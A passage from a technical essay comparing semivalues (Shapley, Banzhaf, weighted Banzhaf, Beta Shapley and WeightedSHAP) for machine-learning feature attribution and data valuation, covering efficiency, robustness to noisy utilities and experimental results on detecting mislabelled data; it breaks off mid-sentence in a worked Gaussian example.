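Efficiency also explains where Shapley's size weights come from. Add up the scores of all n features and look at how often v(T) appears, for a coalition T of t features. It appears with a plus sign whenever one of its t members is the last to join, each time with weight p(t − 1), and with a minus sign whenever one of the n − t outsiders joins it, each time with weight p(t). Only v(N) and v(∅) should survive in the total, so for every size in between

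t · p(t − 1) = (n − t) · p(t)

Since v(N) must appear exactly once, n · p(n − 1) = 1. Working down from s = n − 1 gives p(s) = 1/[n · C(n − 1, s)]. There are C(n − 1, s) contexts of size s, so each size receives a total weight of 1/n. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, criticise Shapley for weighting large and small contexts equally, and trace the equal weights to the efficiency axiom, which requires the attributions to sum to the correct total. The calculation confirms that efficiency forces a semivalue to use these weights, and also shows that these weights guarantee efficiency.

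### Equal totals mean equal semivalues

In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou state a more general result, that two semivalues are identical if their scores have the same sum as each other for every value function. They cite a theorem from Monderer and Samet's 2002 survey, *Variations on the shapley value*.

The discount schedule gives a short proof that two semivalues are identical if their scores have the same sum on every value function. Take a value function whose only non-zero dividend is 1 and belongs to a group of k features. Its scores sum to k·γ(k), so two semivalues with equal sums must have the same γ(k). This holds for every k, so their schedules are the same. Fried proved that a schedule determines the size weights, so the weights are the same too. The proof doesn't depend on the sign of the weights, so it also covers the looser definition that allows negative ones. The Shapley value's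 scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), so it is the only semivalue with that sum, and *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) calls it "the unique efficient semivalue".

The result needs the restriction to semivalues. *WeightedSHAP* restates it for any two attribution methods, which makes it false. Equal division, one of the rules in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026), is a counterexample. It gives every player v(N)/n when v(∅) = 0. Its scores always have the same sum as Shapley's, yet in the six-feature example it gives each feature 7/6, including A, which adds exactly 1 in every context. An explanation can therefore account for the whole prediction and still credit the wrong features. Equal division is linear, symmetric and efficient, so only the dummy axiom rules it out.

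A correct total on one prediction does not identify the method. In the six-feature example, a weighted Banzhaf value with w of about 0.669 also gives a total of 7, because 5w⁴ is then 1. On a model with a single pairwise interaction, the attributions with the same w would total 1.34 times the dividend.

### Rankings and amounts

Fried lists airport landing fees, bankruptcy and cost sharing on networks as classical applications where the Shapley value performs well. Each involves a definite sum of money to collect or hand out. A prediction doesn't have to be paid to anyone, and many users only want to know which features matter most. Kwon and Zou point out in both of their papers that multiplying Shapley values by a positive constant changes their sum but not their order. They conclude that efficiency isn't essential in machine learning.

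The argument is sound, but it doesn't support any other schedule. Multiplying the scores by a constant C multiplies every γ(k) by C and preserves the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The result isn't a semivalue unless C is 1, because a feature that always adds c would score C·c rather than c. Switching from Shapley to Banzhaf changes the proportions, which is why A overtakes B in the six-feature example. Someone who needs only a ranking doesn't need the correct total, but still needs a reason to prefer one set of proportions to another, such as less sensitivity to noise than Shapley or better results in ranking tests.

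Another objection is to the equal split. In the six-feature example, B contributes either 0 or 6 in every context, never the 1.2 that Shapley assigns to it. Leave-one-out gives each of the five group members a score of 6. Their sum is far too large because it counts one joint effect five times, but each score correctly describes the effect of removing that feature. Dividing the 6 equally is a convention that efficiency does not require, since weighted Shapley values split each dividend in proportion to weights the user sets beforehand and also count it exactly once. The case for equal shares is that, without such weights, nothing in a single dividend distinguishes one member from another.

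Defenders of Shapley can accept all this and still object to steep discounts, because people may read scores as amounts, given the identity with the intercept. Suppose the credit applicant in the example sees Banzhaf scores of 1 for home ownership and 0.375 for each of the five conditions, which account for 2.875 of the seven points. The applicant cannot tell from these scores that 4.125 points are missing, or that all of them came from meeting the five conditions together. For a ten-way interaction, the scores would leave out 98 per cent of the effect. Comparing rankings may not reveal the problem, since Zhu and colleagues note that Banzhaf often ranks features much as Shapley does in practice.

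The shortfall arises because Banzhaf scores are the slopes of the additive model that best fits all the coalitions together. In the six-feature example, this model has an intercept of −0.75 and returns 2.125 for the full input, where the true output is 7. Fitting the other 63 coalitions leaves this large error on the one the applicant asked about.

A user of Banzhaf could report the shortfall beside the scores, which would answer much of this complaint and provide information that a list of Shapley values lacks. Shapley gives A a score of 1 and each of the other features 1.2, just as it would if the five conditions each added 1.2 independently. Its total is correct in both cases, so the reader can't tell a joint effect from five separate ones. Banzhaf's total is correct when there are no interactions above pairs, so any gap between its total and v(N) − v(∅) proves that v has dividends of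 order three or more.

However, the absence of a gap does not mean that every interaction was paid out in full. If one triple has a dividend of 8 and another has a dividend of −8, the Banzhaf value leaves out 2 from the first and −2 from the second, and the omissions cancel.

### Rescaling Banzhaf scores

One compromise is to multiply all the Banzhaf scores by the factor that makes them add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the six-feature example, this factor is 7/2.875, or about 2.43.

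| Feature | Banzhaf | Rescaled Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.43 | 1 |
| Each of B to F | 0.375 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| Total | 2.875 | 7 | 7 |

Rescaling corrects the total, but A still ranks first because multiplying every score by the same positive number can't change their order. B's score is still 0.375 times A's, compared with 1.2 times under Shapley. The five-feature group receives 4.57 of the 6 it produced, while A receives 2.43 despite producing only 1. Rescaling leaves the discount on the five-way interaction in place and credits A with part of what the group produced. It also violates the dummy axiom, which requires A's score to be 1.

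Rescaling also breaks linearity. The value function is the sum of one part that contains only A's effect and another that contains only the group's effect. A's part has a Banzhaf total of 1, which is already correct, so its scaling factor is 1. The group's part has a total of 1.875 instead of 6, so its factor is 3.2, and each member's score rises from 0.375 to 1.2. Rescaling the parts separately and then adding them gives the Shapley values, 1 for A and 1.2 for each of the others, whereas rescaling the combined scores gives 2.43 and 0.91.

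The same thing happens with any value function. Rescaling the scores of a single k-way dividend gives each member 1/k of it, so the only linear rule that agrees with rescaling on single dividends is the Shapley value. Rescaled Banzhaf scores differ from Shapley values, so they can't be linear.

Rescaling makes scores harder to compare between applicants. Suppose a second applicant also owns a home but fails one of the five conditions, so the group's dividend is zero. The output is 1, the rescaling factor is 1, and home ownership scores 1. It scored 2.43 for the first applicant, although it adds one point to the output in both cases. Averaging rescaled scores over many applicants would mix these different scales.

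The factor can also be negative. If A's own effect is −3 and the five-way dividend is still 6, the prediction is 3, but the Banzhaf scores add up to −1.125. The factor is then about −2.67, which gives A a score of +7 and each of the other features −1. *WeightedSHAP* ranks features by the absolute size of their scores, so the ranking would not change, but A's score would be positive even though its own effect lowers the output. If the Banzhaf scores add up to zero and the prediction differs from the baseline, no factor can produce the correct total.

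## The case for halving at each order: the Banzhaf value and noisy utilities

If Banzhaf scores don't add up to the prediction and rescaling them creates new problems, anyone who uses them needs another reason to halve each member's share whenever a group grows by one. The best-known reason in machine learning comes from data valuation, where v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the subset S. Neural networks start from random weights and process their training data in random order, so training twice on the same subset gives different accuracies. Wang and Jia (2022) asked in *Data Banzhaf* which semivalue this randomness affects least.

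They took the true v(S) to be the expected accuracy over all random seeds. Training on every subset many times and averaging would recover it, but one training run per subset already takes a lot of computation. They therefore looked for size weights that keep the ranking of training points stable when v is noisy.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

Wang and Jia demonstrated the problem on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after giving a random tenth of them wrong labels. They trained five models on each sampled subset, each with a different seed, and computed five sets of values. They compared the runs on 20 images, five of them mislabelled. The mean rank correlation between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings that change this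 much between seeds can't be used to decide which images need relabelling.

The three methods were each allowed 50,000 evaluations of v but used them differently. For Shapley, Wang and Jia used permutation sampling, which adds the training points one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the accuracy. One ordering of 2,000 images takes about 2,000 evaluations, so the method covered only about 25 orderings, and each image's Shapley value was an average of about 25 marginal contributions.

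For Banzhaf they introduced the maximum-sample-reuse estimator. It draws subsets by tossing a fair coin for each training point, and estimates the score of point i as

(mean of v over the sampled subsets with i) − (mean of v over the sampled subsets without i)

Every evaluation contributes to every point's score, so each image's Banzhaf value compared two averages of about 25,000 evaluations. The number of evaluations this estimator needs to bring all the scores within ε of their true values grows as 1/ε² and only logarithmically with the number of points, n. The bound for estimating each score separately is n times larger. The method doesn't carry over to Shapley values, because coin tosses over 2,000 images almost always produce subsets of around 1,000, while Shapley gives equal total weight to every size. Correcting for the difference requires enormous, numerically unstable weights.

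Much of the gap between 0.038 and 0.856 may come from the estimators. If each evaluation has independent noise with variance σ², an average of 25 marginal contributions has a noise variance of 2σ²/25. The difference between two averages of 25,000 evaluations has a variance of 2σ²/25,000, which is 1,000 times smaller. Leave-one-out needs only 2,001 different subsets, so its budget allowed about 25 repetitions of each, and its scores were about as noisy as Shapley's. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their results depend on the estimators, and they chose the best one known for each value to limit this effect.

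The five runs also shared their sampled subsets. If a subset sample favoured certain images, it favoured them in all five runs, which increased the agreement. The 0.856 therefore measures how stable the ranking is under retraining on the same subsets, and it could be high even if the ranking were far from the true Banzhaf ranking. The experiment is still a good argument for using the Banzhaf value together with its estimator on a fixed computing budget, but it is much weaker evidence about the discount schedule.

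The same difficulty affects a second experiment, in which Wang and Jia controlled the noise by averaging v(S) over a varying number of training runs. Banzhaf again had the most stable ranking, and its lead grew with the noise. But a budget of 2,000 subsets allowed the Shapley estimator to sample only about four orderings of the 500 CIFAR-10 images.

### How much noise a ranking can absorb

Wang and Jia's theory avoids this difficulty because it compares exact values. It starts from two training points, i and j, and the contexts that contain neither of them. For each context size s, let Δ(s) be the average of

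v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over all such contexts S of size s. The pair is τ-distinguishable if Δ(s) ≥ τ for every s from 0 to n − 2, where τ is a positive number. In other words, i must be the better addition by at least τ, on average, at every context size.

Wang and Jia treat v as a list of 2^n numbers, one for each coalition, and measure noise as the Euclidean distance between the true list and the noisy one. The safety margin of a semivalue is the smallest distance at which noise can tie or reverse the scores of a τ-distinguishable pair. This is a worst-case measure, as if an adversary who knew the size weights had chosen the noise to disrupt the ranking. They chose it because the distribution of training noise is hard to derive. Even for linear regression with one variable and a random starting point, the validation error follows a distribution with no convenient formula.

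They give these safety margins:

- Leave-one-out: τ
- Shapley: τ(n − 1) / √(Σ over s from 0 to n − 2 of 1/C(n − 2, s))
- Banzhaf: τ · 2^(n/2 − 1)

With ten training points, the sum in Shapley's formula is about 2.37, so the Shapley value's margin is 9τ/√2.37, or about 5.8τ. The margin is τ for leave-one-out and 16τ for Banzhaf. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf.

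### Why equal weights win

The result follows from a formula for the difference between two scores. Write out the scores of i and j, subtract, and collect the terms for each context S that contains neither point:

score of i − score of j = Σ over S of [p(s) + p(s + 1)] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

Call the first bracket q(s). Over all 2^(n−2) contexts, the q(s) add up to 1, because they are the weights the semivalue would have with one point fewer. So if the pair is τ-distinguishable, its scores differ by at least τ under every semivalue, and by exactly τ when every Δ(s) equals τ. The worst-case gap is therefore the same for all semivalues, and they differ only in how easily noise can close it.

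Noise closes the gap most efficiently by concentrating on the coalitions with the largest weights. The shortest distance that produces a tie is

τ / √(2 · Σ over S of q(s)²)

The best weights minimize their sum of squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, weights with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The Banzhaf value achieves this minimum because it gives every context the same weight. Leave-one-out puts all of its weight on a single context, which makes the sum as large as possible.

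This formula gives margins smaller than the published ones by a factor of √2. Leave-one-out is a simple example, because its ranking of i and j depends only on the accuracy without i and the accuracy without j. If these differ by τ, moving each by τ/2 towards the other produces a tie. The distance is √(τ²/4 + τ²/4), or about 0.71τ, rather than τ. Wang and Jia's proof counts only one of the two coalitions that appear for each S. With the correction, the margins for ten points are about 0.71τ, 4.1τ and 11.3τ. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so their order by margin doesn't change.

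Wang and Jia also note that the Banzhaf value isn't the only one with the largest margin. The proof requires p(s) + p(s + 1) to be constant, which allows weights that alternate between even and odd context sizes. They dismiss these alternatives as unnatural, but the discount schedule gives a better reason to ignore them. If the q's are equal, then γ(k) = 1/2^(k−1) at every order up to n − 1, so the alternatives differ from Banzhaf only in how they treat the n-way dividend. Every point gets the same share of that dividend, so the score differences and the ranking are the same as Banzhaf's. Among semivalues with a mixing measure, Banzhaf is the only one that qualifies once n is at least four, because only Banzhaf has both γ(2) = 1/2 and γ(3) = 1/4.

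The argument also holds when the noise is random rather than adversarial. If each coalition's utility has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the difference between two scores has standard deviation σ√(2 · Σ q²), which equal weights again minimise. For ten points, the standard deviation is 1.41σ under leave-one-out, 0.24σ under Shapley and 0.09σ under Banzhaf.

Banzhaf's margin grows exponentially with the number of points n, but so does the total length of the noise. Noise of typical size σ on each of 2^n coalitions has a length of about σ · 2^(n/2). Banzhaf's corrected margin therefore corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35τ per coalition for any n. Shapley's corresponds to about 0.13τ for ten points and approaches zero as n grows.

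A more serious limit is that τ-distinguishability requires i to be better than j on average at every context size, so all semivalues already rank i above j when there is no noise. The margin measures how well a semivalue preserves this shared order under noise. It doesn't apply to pairs whose true order depends on the weights, such as A and B in the six-feature example. A adds 1 more than B when at most three of the other four features are present, but 5 less when all four are, so the pair isn't τ-distinguishable in either direction. The theorem therefore can't be used to decide whether the Banzhaf order, with A first, or the Shapley order, with B first, is correct.

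### Weighting data and finding wrong labels

A stable ranking is useful only if it puts the right points first. Wang and Jia tested this on 13 classification datasets, using neural networks and 100,000 evaluations for each of the main sampled values. In one task, they trained a model by selecting higher-valued points more often. Banzhaf gave the best or tied-best accuracy on 11 datasets, though often by a small margin. On MNIST, it reached 0.745 against Shapley's 0.740, with standard errors of nearly 0.03.

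In the other task, they gave a tenth of the training points wrong labels and flagged the tenth with the lowest values. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the proportion of flagged points that are mislabelled with the proportion of mislabelled points that are flagged. Flagging points at random would give about 0.1.

| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
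| Click | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Vehicle | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Pol | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| CPU | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Wang and Jia judged Banzhaf the best overall. It beat Shapley on eight of the 13 datasets, tied on one and lost on four, and the losses on Wind and Fraud were by far the largest differences in either direction. Beta Shapley values, which they included as baselines, also beat Banzhaf on several datasets.

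The results varied with dataset size. Banzhaf was ahead on all four of the largest datasets. On the nine smaller ones it won four and lost four, and each win was within a standard error. The same budget allows 50 orderings of 2,000 images but 500 orderings of 200 points, so Shapley's estimates were much less noisy on small datasets. One would expect this pattern if Banzhaf's advantage came largely from its estimator. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it gives little support to the view that halving is the better discount for finding wrong labels.

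### When some coalitions are noisier than others

The safety margin counts an error of a given size equally in every coalition. If training on small subsets is much less predictable than training on large ones, or the reverse, it makes sense to rely more on the coalitions with less noise. *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) analyzes the argument when noise varies in this way.

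They describe the noise with a simple model called Kronecker noise. Each training point i has two random numbers, a_i and b_i, with mean zero. The noise in v(S) is the product of b_i for all points in S and a_i for all points outside it. The pairs are independent from point to point and have the same covariance matrix, in which a_i has variance σ₁₁, b_i has variance σ₂₂ and their covariance is σ₁₂. The noise in a coalition of s points then has variance

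σ₁₁^(n−s) · σ₂₂^s

so each added point multiplies the variance by σ₂₂/σ₁₁. When the two variances are equal, all coalitions are equally noisy.

Li and Yu look for the semivalue whose vector of scores has the lowest worst-case entropy, which measures how widely the scores can spread under any noise with the given covariances. Gaussian noise has the highest entropy for a given covariance matrix, so the problem reduces to minimising the determinant of the scores' covariance matrix. They prove that if σ₁₂ is smaller than both variances, the solution for every n is the weighted Banzhaf value with

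w = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂)

and that no other semivalue does as well once n is greater than three. Equal variances give w = 1/2, the ordinary Banzhaf value.

We can derive the formula for w directly if we compare only weighted Banzhaf values with each other. Under Kronecker noise, the noise in the score of i factors into

(b_i − a_i) · Π over j ≠ i of [(1 − w)a_j + w·b_j]

Each factor in the product has variance (1 − w)²σ₁₁ + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂ + w²σ₂₂. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Li and Yu's formula. This is the same problem as combining readings from two instruments of different quality, where the better one gets more weight. At this w, the errors in different points' scores are also uncorrelated.

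For example, with ten points and σ₁₁ = 1.5, σ₂₂ = 0.5 and σ₁₂ = 0, noise falls as coalitions grow, and the best w is 0.75. Each factor then has a variance of 0.375, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary Banzhaf value, so over nine factors the noise variance of a score falls to about 7.5 per cent of Banzhaf's. Li and Yu simulated noise with these two variances, and with the variances swapped, for a range of values of σ₁₂. Their formula predicted well which w would give the most stable ranking, and the predicted w often differed from 1/2.

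The equal-variance case agrees with the one experiment in which Wang and Jia removed estimation error. They computed exact values for ten synthetic points and added Gaussian noise of the same size to every coalition. Li and Yu say the result confirmed that the Banzhaf value was the most robust, as both theories predict.

Real training noise need not follow this model, so Li and Yu also fitted it to data. They estimated the covariances of v across all subsets of ten training points, then chose the σ₁₁, σ₂₂ and σ₁₂ that minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and those estimates. The fitted w was 0.5255 for the iris dataset and 0.5341 for the phoneme dataset, and in both cases it gave more consistent rankings than the other values they compared. But both weights are so close to 1/2 that the ordinary Banzhaf value was nearly optimal for these datasets. The fit also requires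 the covariances of all 2^n coalitions, which is possible for ten points but not for a thousand.

For larger datasets, Li and Yu therefore tried 21 values of w from 0 to 1 and measured how well the rankings agreed across ten seeds. The same sample-reuse estimator works for every w strictly between 0 and 1 if each point enters a subset with probability w instead of 1/2, so comparing these values is fairer than comparing Banzhaf with Shapley. The most stable w was 1/2 on only one of the 20 datasets, letter. The table shows a selection of the datasets, including letter, and also gives the w that was best at finding wrong labels.

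| Dataset | Most stable w | Rank correlation at that w | Rank correlation for Banzhaf | Best w for finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 0 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.05 |
| Gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.50 |
| Covertype | 0.35 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.05 |
| Letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.05 |
| Bank marketing | 0.75 | 0.895 | 0.814 | 0.05 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.05 |
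| Phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.05 |

Picking the best of 21 values after seeing the results favours values other than 1/2, which could explain the difference on covertype, since it is well within the variation between runs. The difference on gas is far too large to explain this way. For phoneme, the most stable w with 1,000 points was 0.85, whereas Li and Yu had fitted 0.53 with ten points under somewhat different settings. A fit on a few points is therefore a poor guide to the best weights for a full dataset.

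On 16 of the 20 datasets, the most stable w was below 1/2. Under Kronecker noise, this would mean that larger coalitions are noisier. It could also mean that training points differ more in small coalitions, where each one may change the model more. The stability of a ranking depends on both the noise and how far apart the true scores are, but the entropy criterion depends only on the noise.

The bioresponse result shows why stability can't be the only goal. The ranking at w = 0 was almost perfectly reproducible, but it leaves out every interaction between training points.

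Li and Yu found that the most stable w was never the best one for detecting wrong labels. On the 2dplanes dataset, w = 0.80 gave the most stable ranking, but w = 0.05 was best at detecting wrong labels, with an F1 score of 0.61 against 0.35 for the Banzhaf value. The best w for this task was below 1/2 in 19 of the 20 datasets, and it was 0.05 in 13 of them. At w = 0.05, each member of a pair receives 1/20 of the pair's dividend and each member of a triple receives 1/400 of the triple's, so the scores depend almost entirely on very small groups.

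These experiments also reverse one of Wang and Jia's negative results. On the wind dataset, Li and Yu's F1 scores were 0.62 for Banzhaf and 0.36 for Shapley, whereas Wang and Jia found 0.36 for Banzhaf and 0.57 for Shapley. Li and Yu used 1,000 training points and logistic regression trained in a single pass instead of a small neural network. The ranking of semivalues on one dataset can therefore change with the model and the amount of data.

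### Changing the measure of performance

v can change with the choice of performance measure as well as with the random seed. Someone valuing data for a classifier could reasonably use accuracy, F1 score or several other measures. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, compared the rankings that accuracy and F1 produce on eight datasets, typically with 100 training points. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings for some of these datasets, where −1 means the order is completely reversed.

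| Dataset | Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Banzhaf had the most stable ranking on seven of the eight datasets and the least stable on pol. The difference was large on credit, where switching from accuracy to F1 tended to reverse the order of two points under Shapley but usually preserved it under Banzhaf.

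Tamine and colleagues explain this by measuring, at each context size, how closely two performance measures agree on which points contribute most. If, as they assume, contributions at different sizes are uncorrelated, a semivalue's stability depends on the average of this agreement across sizes, with each size weighted by the square of the total weight the semivalue puts on it. On titanic, agreement was highest for medium-sized contexts, where Banzhaf concentrates its weight. On breast, it was high at every size, so the choice of semivalue made little difference. This supports Banzhaf for a different reason from the safety margin, because its advantage here depends on performance measures agreeing most at medium sizes, which is not guaranteed.

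Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, are more sceptical. They argue that a machine-learning task rarely determines v completely, even when everyone agrees on the final model. An analyst must still decide how to handle subsets too small for normal training, whether to report an error or its square root, and how much worse a false positive is than a missed case. These choices can change how credit is divided without changing the model trained on all the data. Someone who wants to favour certain contributors can search through the defensible options with little extra computation, because many of them reuse the same trained models.

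Diehl and Wilson found that Banzhaf rankings held up well when they changed the treatment of small subsets, because Banzhaf gives those subsets so little weight. With 100 training points, contexts of fewer than ten points get 10 per cent of the total weight under Shapley and practically none under Banzhaf. But when they replaced mean squared error with its square root, or varied the relative cost of a false positive from 1 to 1.5, Banzhaf's rankings were about as unstable as Shapley's.

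Both studies vary the balance between types of classification error, but they measure stability differently, which may be why the result for costs seems to conflict with the findings of Tamine and colleagues. Tamine and colleagues compare whole rankings under two measures, while Diehl and Wilson record the gap between each point's best and worst rank across 100 cost ratios. A ranking can keep its overall order while individual points move a long way, and the stability of individual ranks matters more to someone whose payment depends on one point's rank.

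Leave-one-out has the smallest safety margin of the three values that Wang and Jia compared, but Diehl and Wilson point out that its ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation of the performance score. Leave-one-out compares only the scores of the models trained without each point, and an increasing transformation keeps those scores in the same order. Banzhaf and Shapley average differences over many contexts, and a transformation can stretch the differences in some contexts more than in others, which can change the ranking.

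## The case for fitting the weights to the task: Beta Shapley and WeightedSHAP

The noise arguments for the Banzhaf value and its weighted versions support weights that keep a ranking stable when v is uncertain. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou instead start by asking at which context sizes a point's own effect is easiest to see. Adding a sixth example to a training set of five can change a model completely, while adding one to a set of 5,000 usually changes very little. Kwon and Zou conclude that we learn more about a training point from small contexts and that these should get most of the weight.

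### Signal and noise in small training sets

Kwon and Zou measured this with simulated datasets of 500 points. For each context size, they calculated the expected value and standard deviation of a fixed point's average marginal contribution across randomly drawn datasets, then divided the first by the second. This signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as contexts grew, in both regression and classification. The noise here comes from which other points are in the dataset, whereas the noise in Wang and Jia's theory comes from retraining on the same points.

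The evidence that small contexts are better comes from the measurements, because the accompanying theorem doesn't establish it. Under the theorem, if j is small compared with √n, the variance of a point's average contribution to contexts of j − 1 others is close to j²ζ₁/n, where ζ₁ measures how strongly the contribution depends on any one of those others. Despite the factor j², the variance need not grow with j, because ζ₁ also changes with j. Suppose contributions shrink as 1/j², and replacing one point in the context changes them by a fraction of about 1/j. Then ζ₁ shrinks as 1/j⁶ and the standard deviation as 1/j², as fast as the average contribution, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant.

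In a more direct test, Kwon and Zou flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of 200 training points. At small context sizes, correctly labelled points contributed clearly more than mislabelled ones. At context sizes above about 150 points, the confidence bands of the two groups overlapped on all four datasets they plotted.

Their preferred schedule for such tasks is Beta(16,1), under which the average context contains 1/17 of the other points, or about 12 out of 199. Each member of a pair receives 1/17 of the pair's dividend, and each member of a triple receives 1/153, compared with 1/2 and 1/3 under Shapley. Interactions still matter despite these small fractions, because a point in a dataset of 200 belongs to 199 pairs and 19,701 triples. Its marginal contribution to a random context therefore includes, on average, about 12 pair dividends and 129 triple dividends.

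### Finding wrong labels and removing points

Kwon and Zou tested several schedules on 15 classification datasets, again with 200 training points and a tenth of the labels flipped. They used logistic regression and repeated each experiment 50 times. To find mislabelled points, they split the values into two clusters and flagged every point whose value was below the mean of the lower cluster. In a second task, they trained a model on a quarter of the data, drawing higher-valued points more often. The table gives averages over the datasets.

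| Value | Pair discount γ(2) | F1 for finding wrong labels | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts of one point only | 1/199 | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16,1) | 1/17 | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 1/5 | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 4/5 | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.178 | 0.564 |

Beta(16,1) beat Shapley at finding wrong labels on 13 of the 15 datasets, tied on CIFAR-10 and lost on pol. The average gain was a modest 0.047, but on the fraud dataset F1 rose from 0.427 to 0.591. Schedules that favour large contexts did far worse than Shapley, and in the second task they did worse than choosing points at random, which gave an accuracy of 0.722. Li and Yu's later experiments support the same direction, since the w that most often worked best for this task was 0.05, close to the pair discount of 1/17.

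Estimation error is a less likely explanation here than in Wang and Jia's comparison of Banzhaf with Shapley. Kwon and Zou kept sampling until a convergence statistic fell below 1.0005, which is stricter than the common threshold of 1.1, rather than stopping at a fixed budget.

The result changed when Kwon and Zou removed points, with Shapley doing slightly better than the other methods, including Beta(16,1). They deleted up to 100 of the 200 points, starting with the lowest values, and retrained the model at each step. They explain that removal starts from the complete dataset, so a point's effect in large contexts matters. When they instead started from ten random points and added the most valuable ones first, Beta(16,1) raised accuracy fastest. The best discount thus depended on how much data was present when points were removed or added.

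The appliedAI TransferLab, which develops the data-valuation library pyDVL, criticised the argument for ignoring how unreliable very small training sets are. With 200 points, Beta(16,1) puts about 55 per cent of its weight on contexts of fewer than ten points, compared with 5 per cent under Shapley. The TransferLab suggested that giving the smallest contexts very little weight might work better, and noted that Kwon and Zou's code skips them. If the code does skip them, the published results don't use exactly the Beta(16,1) weights. In the table, using only contexts of one point did worse than Beta(16,1), which also suggests that small contexts can be given too much weight. Kwon and Zou attribute the worse result to training failures.

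### Choosing a schedule for each prediction

For features, Kwon and Zou don't recommend a fixed schedule. Their method, WeightedSHAP, tries several schedules and keeps the one that does best on a measure chosen by the user. They use the conditional removal rule, which they approximate by training a neural network to predict the model's output from any subset of features. In their experiments, the method then works as follows for each input:

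1. Estimate each feature's average marginal contribution at every context size.
2. Combine these averages under each candidate schedule, and rank the features by the absolute size of their scores.
3. Reveal the features in that order. After each one, record how far the expected output is from the actual prediction, and add up these errors.
4. Keep the schedule with the smallest total error.

Written as a formula, with v(S) as the expected output when only the features in S are known, the quantity to minimise is

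Σ over k from 1 to n of |v(N) − v(top k features)|

WeightedSHAP selects the weights using a measure that Kwon and Zou call the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP). It does this separately for every input, so two predictions from the same model can have different weights on coalition sizes.

The paper mentions 13 candidates but lists the following 12. The last column gives B's score in the six-feature example, where A always scores 1.

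| Candidate | γ(2) | γ(3) | γ(5) | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.059 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Beta(8,1) | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.4 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Beta(1,2) | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 2 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 3 |
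| Beta(1,8) | 0.889 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 4 |
| Beta(1,16) | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Beta(1,32) | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.889 | 5.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The first five candidates rank A first. Revealing A gives an output of 1, which is 6 short of the prediction, and the error stays at 6 until all five group members are revealed, so the total error is 5 × 6 = 30. The other seven candidates rank the group first. Their error is 7 for four steps and 1 for the fifth, for a total of 29. This is the lower total, so WeightedSHAP ranks the group ahead of A.

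However, all seven of those candidates have the same total because AUP depends only on the ranking of the features, so it can justify their order but not their scores. B's score could be anything from 1.2 to 6, and the published algorithm keeps whichever tied candidate it tries last.

### When AUP agrees with Shapley

The six-feature example belongs to a class of models for which we can work out the best order. In these models, the features form groups that don't overlap, and each group has one positive dividend. A group with dividend d adds d to the error at every step until all its members are present. Revealing each group's members together is best, since revealing some of them early only delays other groups.

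Consider two neighbouring groups, with dividends d₁ and d₂ and with k₁ and k₂ members. Putting the first group ahead makes the second wait k₁ extra steps, at a cost of d₂k₁. The opposite order costs d₁k₂. The first group should therefore go ahead if d₂k₁ < d₁k₂, which is the same as

d₁/k₁ > d₂/k₂

Each member's Shapley value is d/k. For these models, apart from ties between groups, Shapley's discount of 1/k gives the lowest possible AUP, however large the groups are. Shapley can do badly on AUP only if effects overlap or work against each other.

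### Where Shapley ranks two features differently

Kwon and Zou's theoretical examples have such effects. They use linear models with correlated Gaussian features and derive the exact marginal contributions at each context size. In one example, the model is 1.5x₁ + x₂, where the features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6.

Take the input (1, −2), where the prediction is −0.5. Knowing that x₁ = 1, we expect x₂ to be 0.6, so v({1}) = 2.1. Knowing that x₂ = −2, we expect x₁ to be −1.2, so v({2}) = −3.8. The Shapley values are

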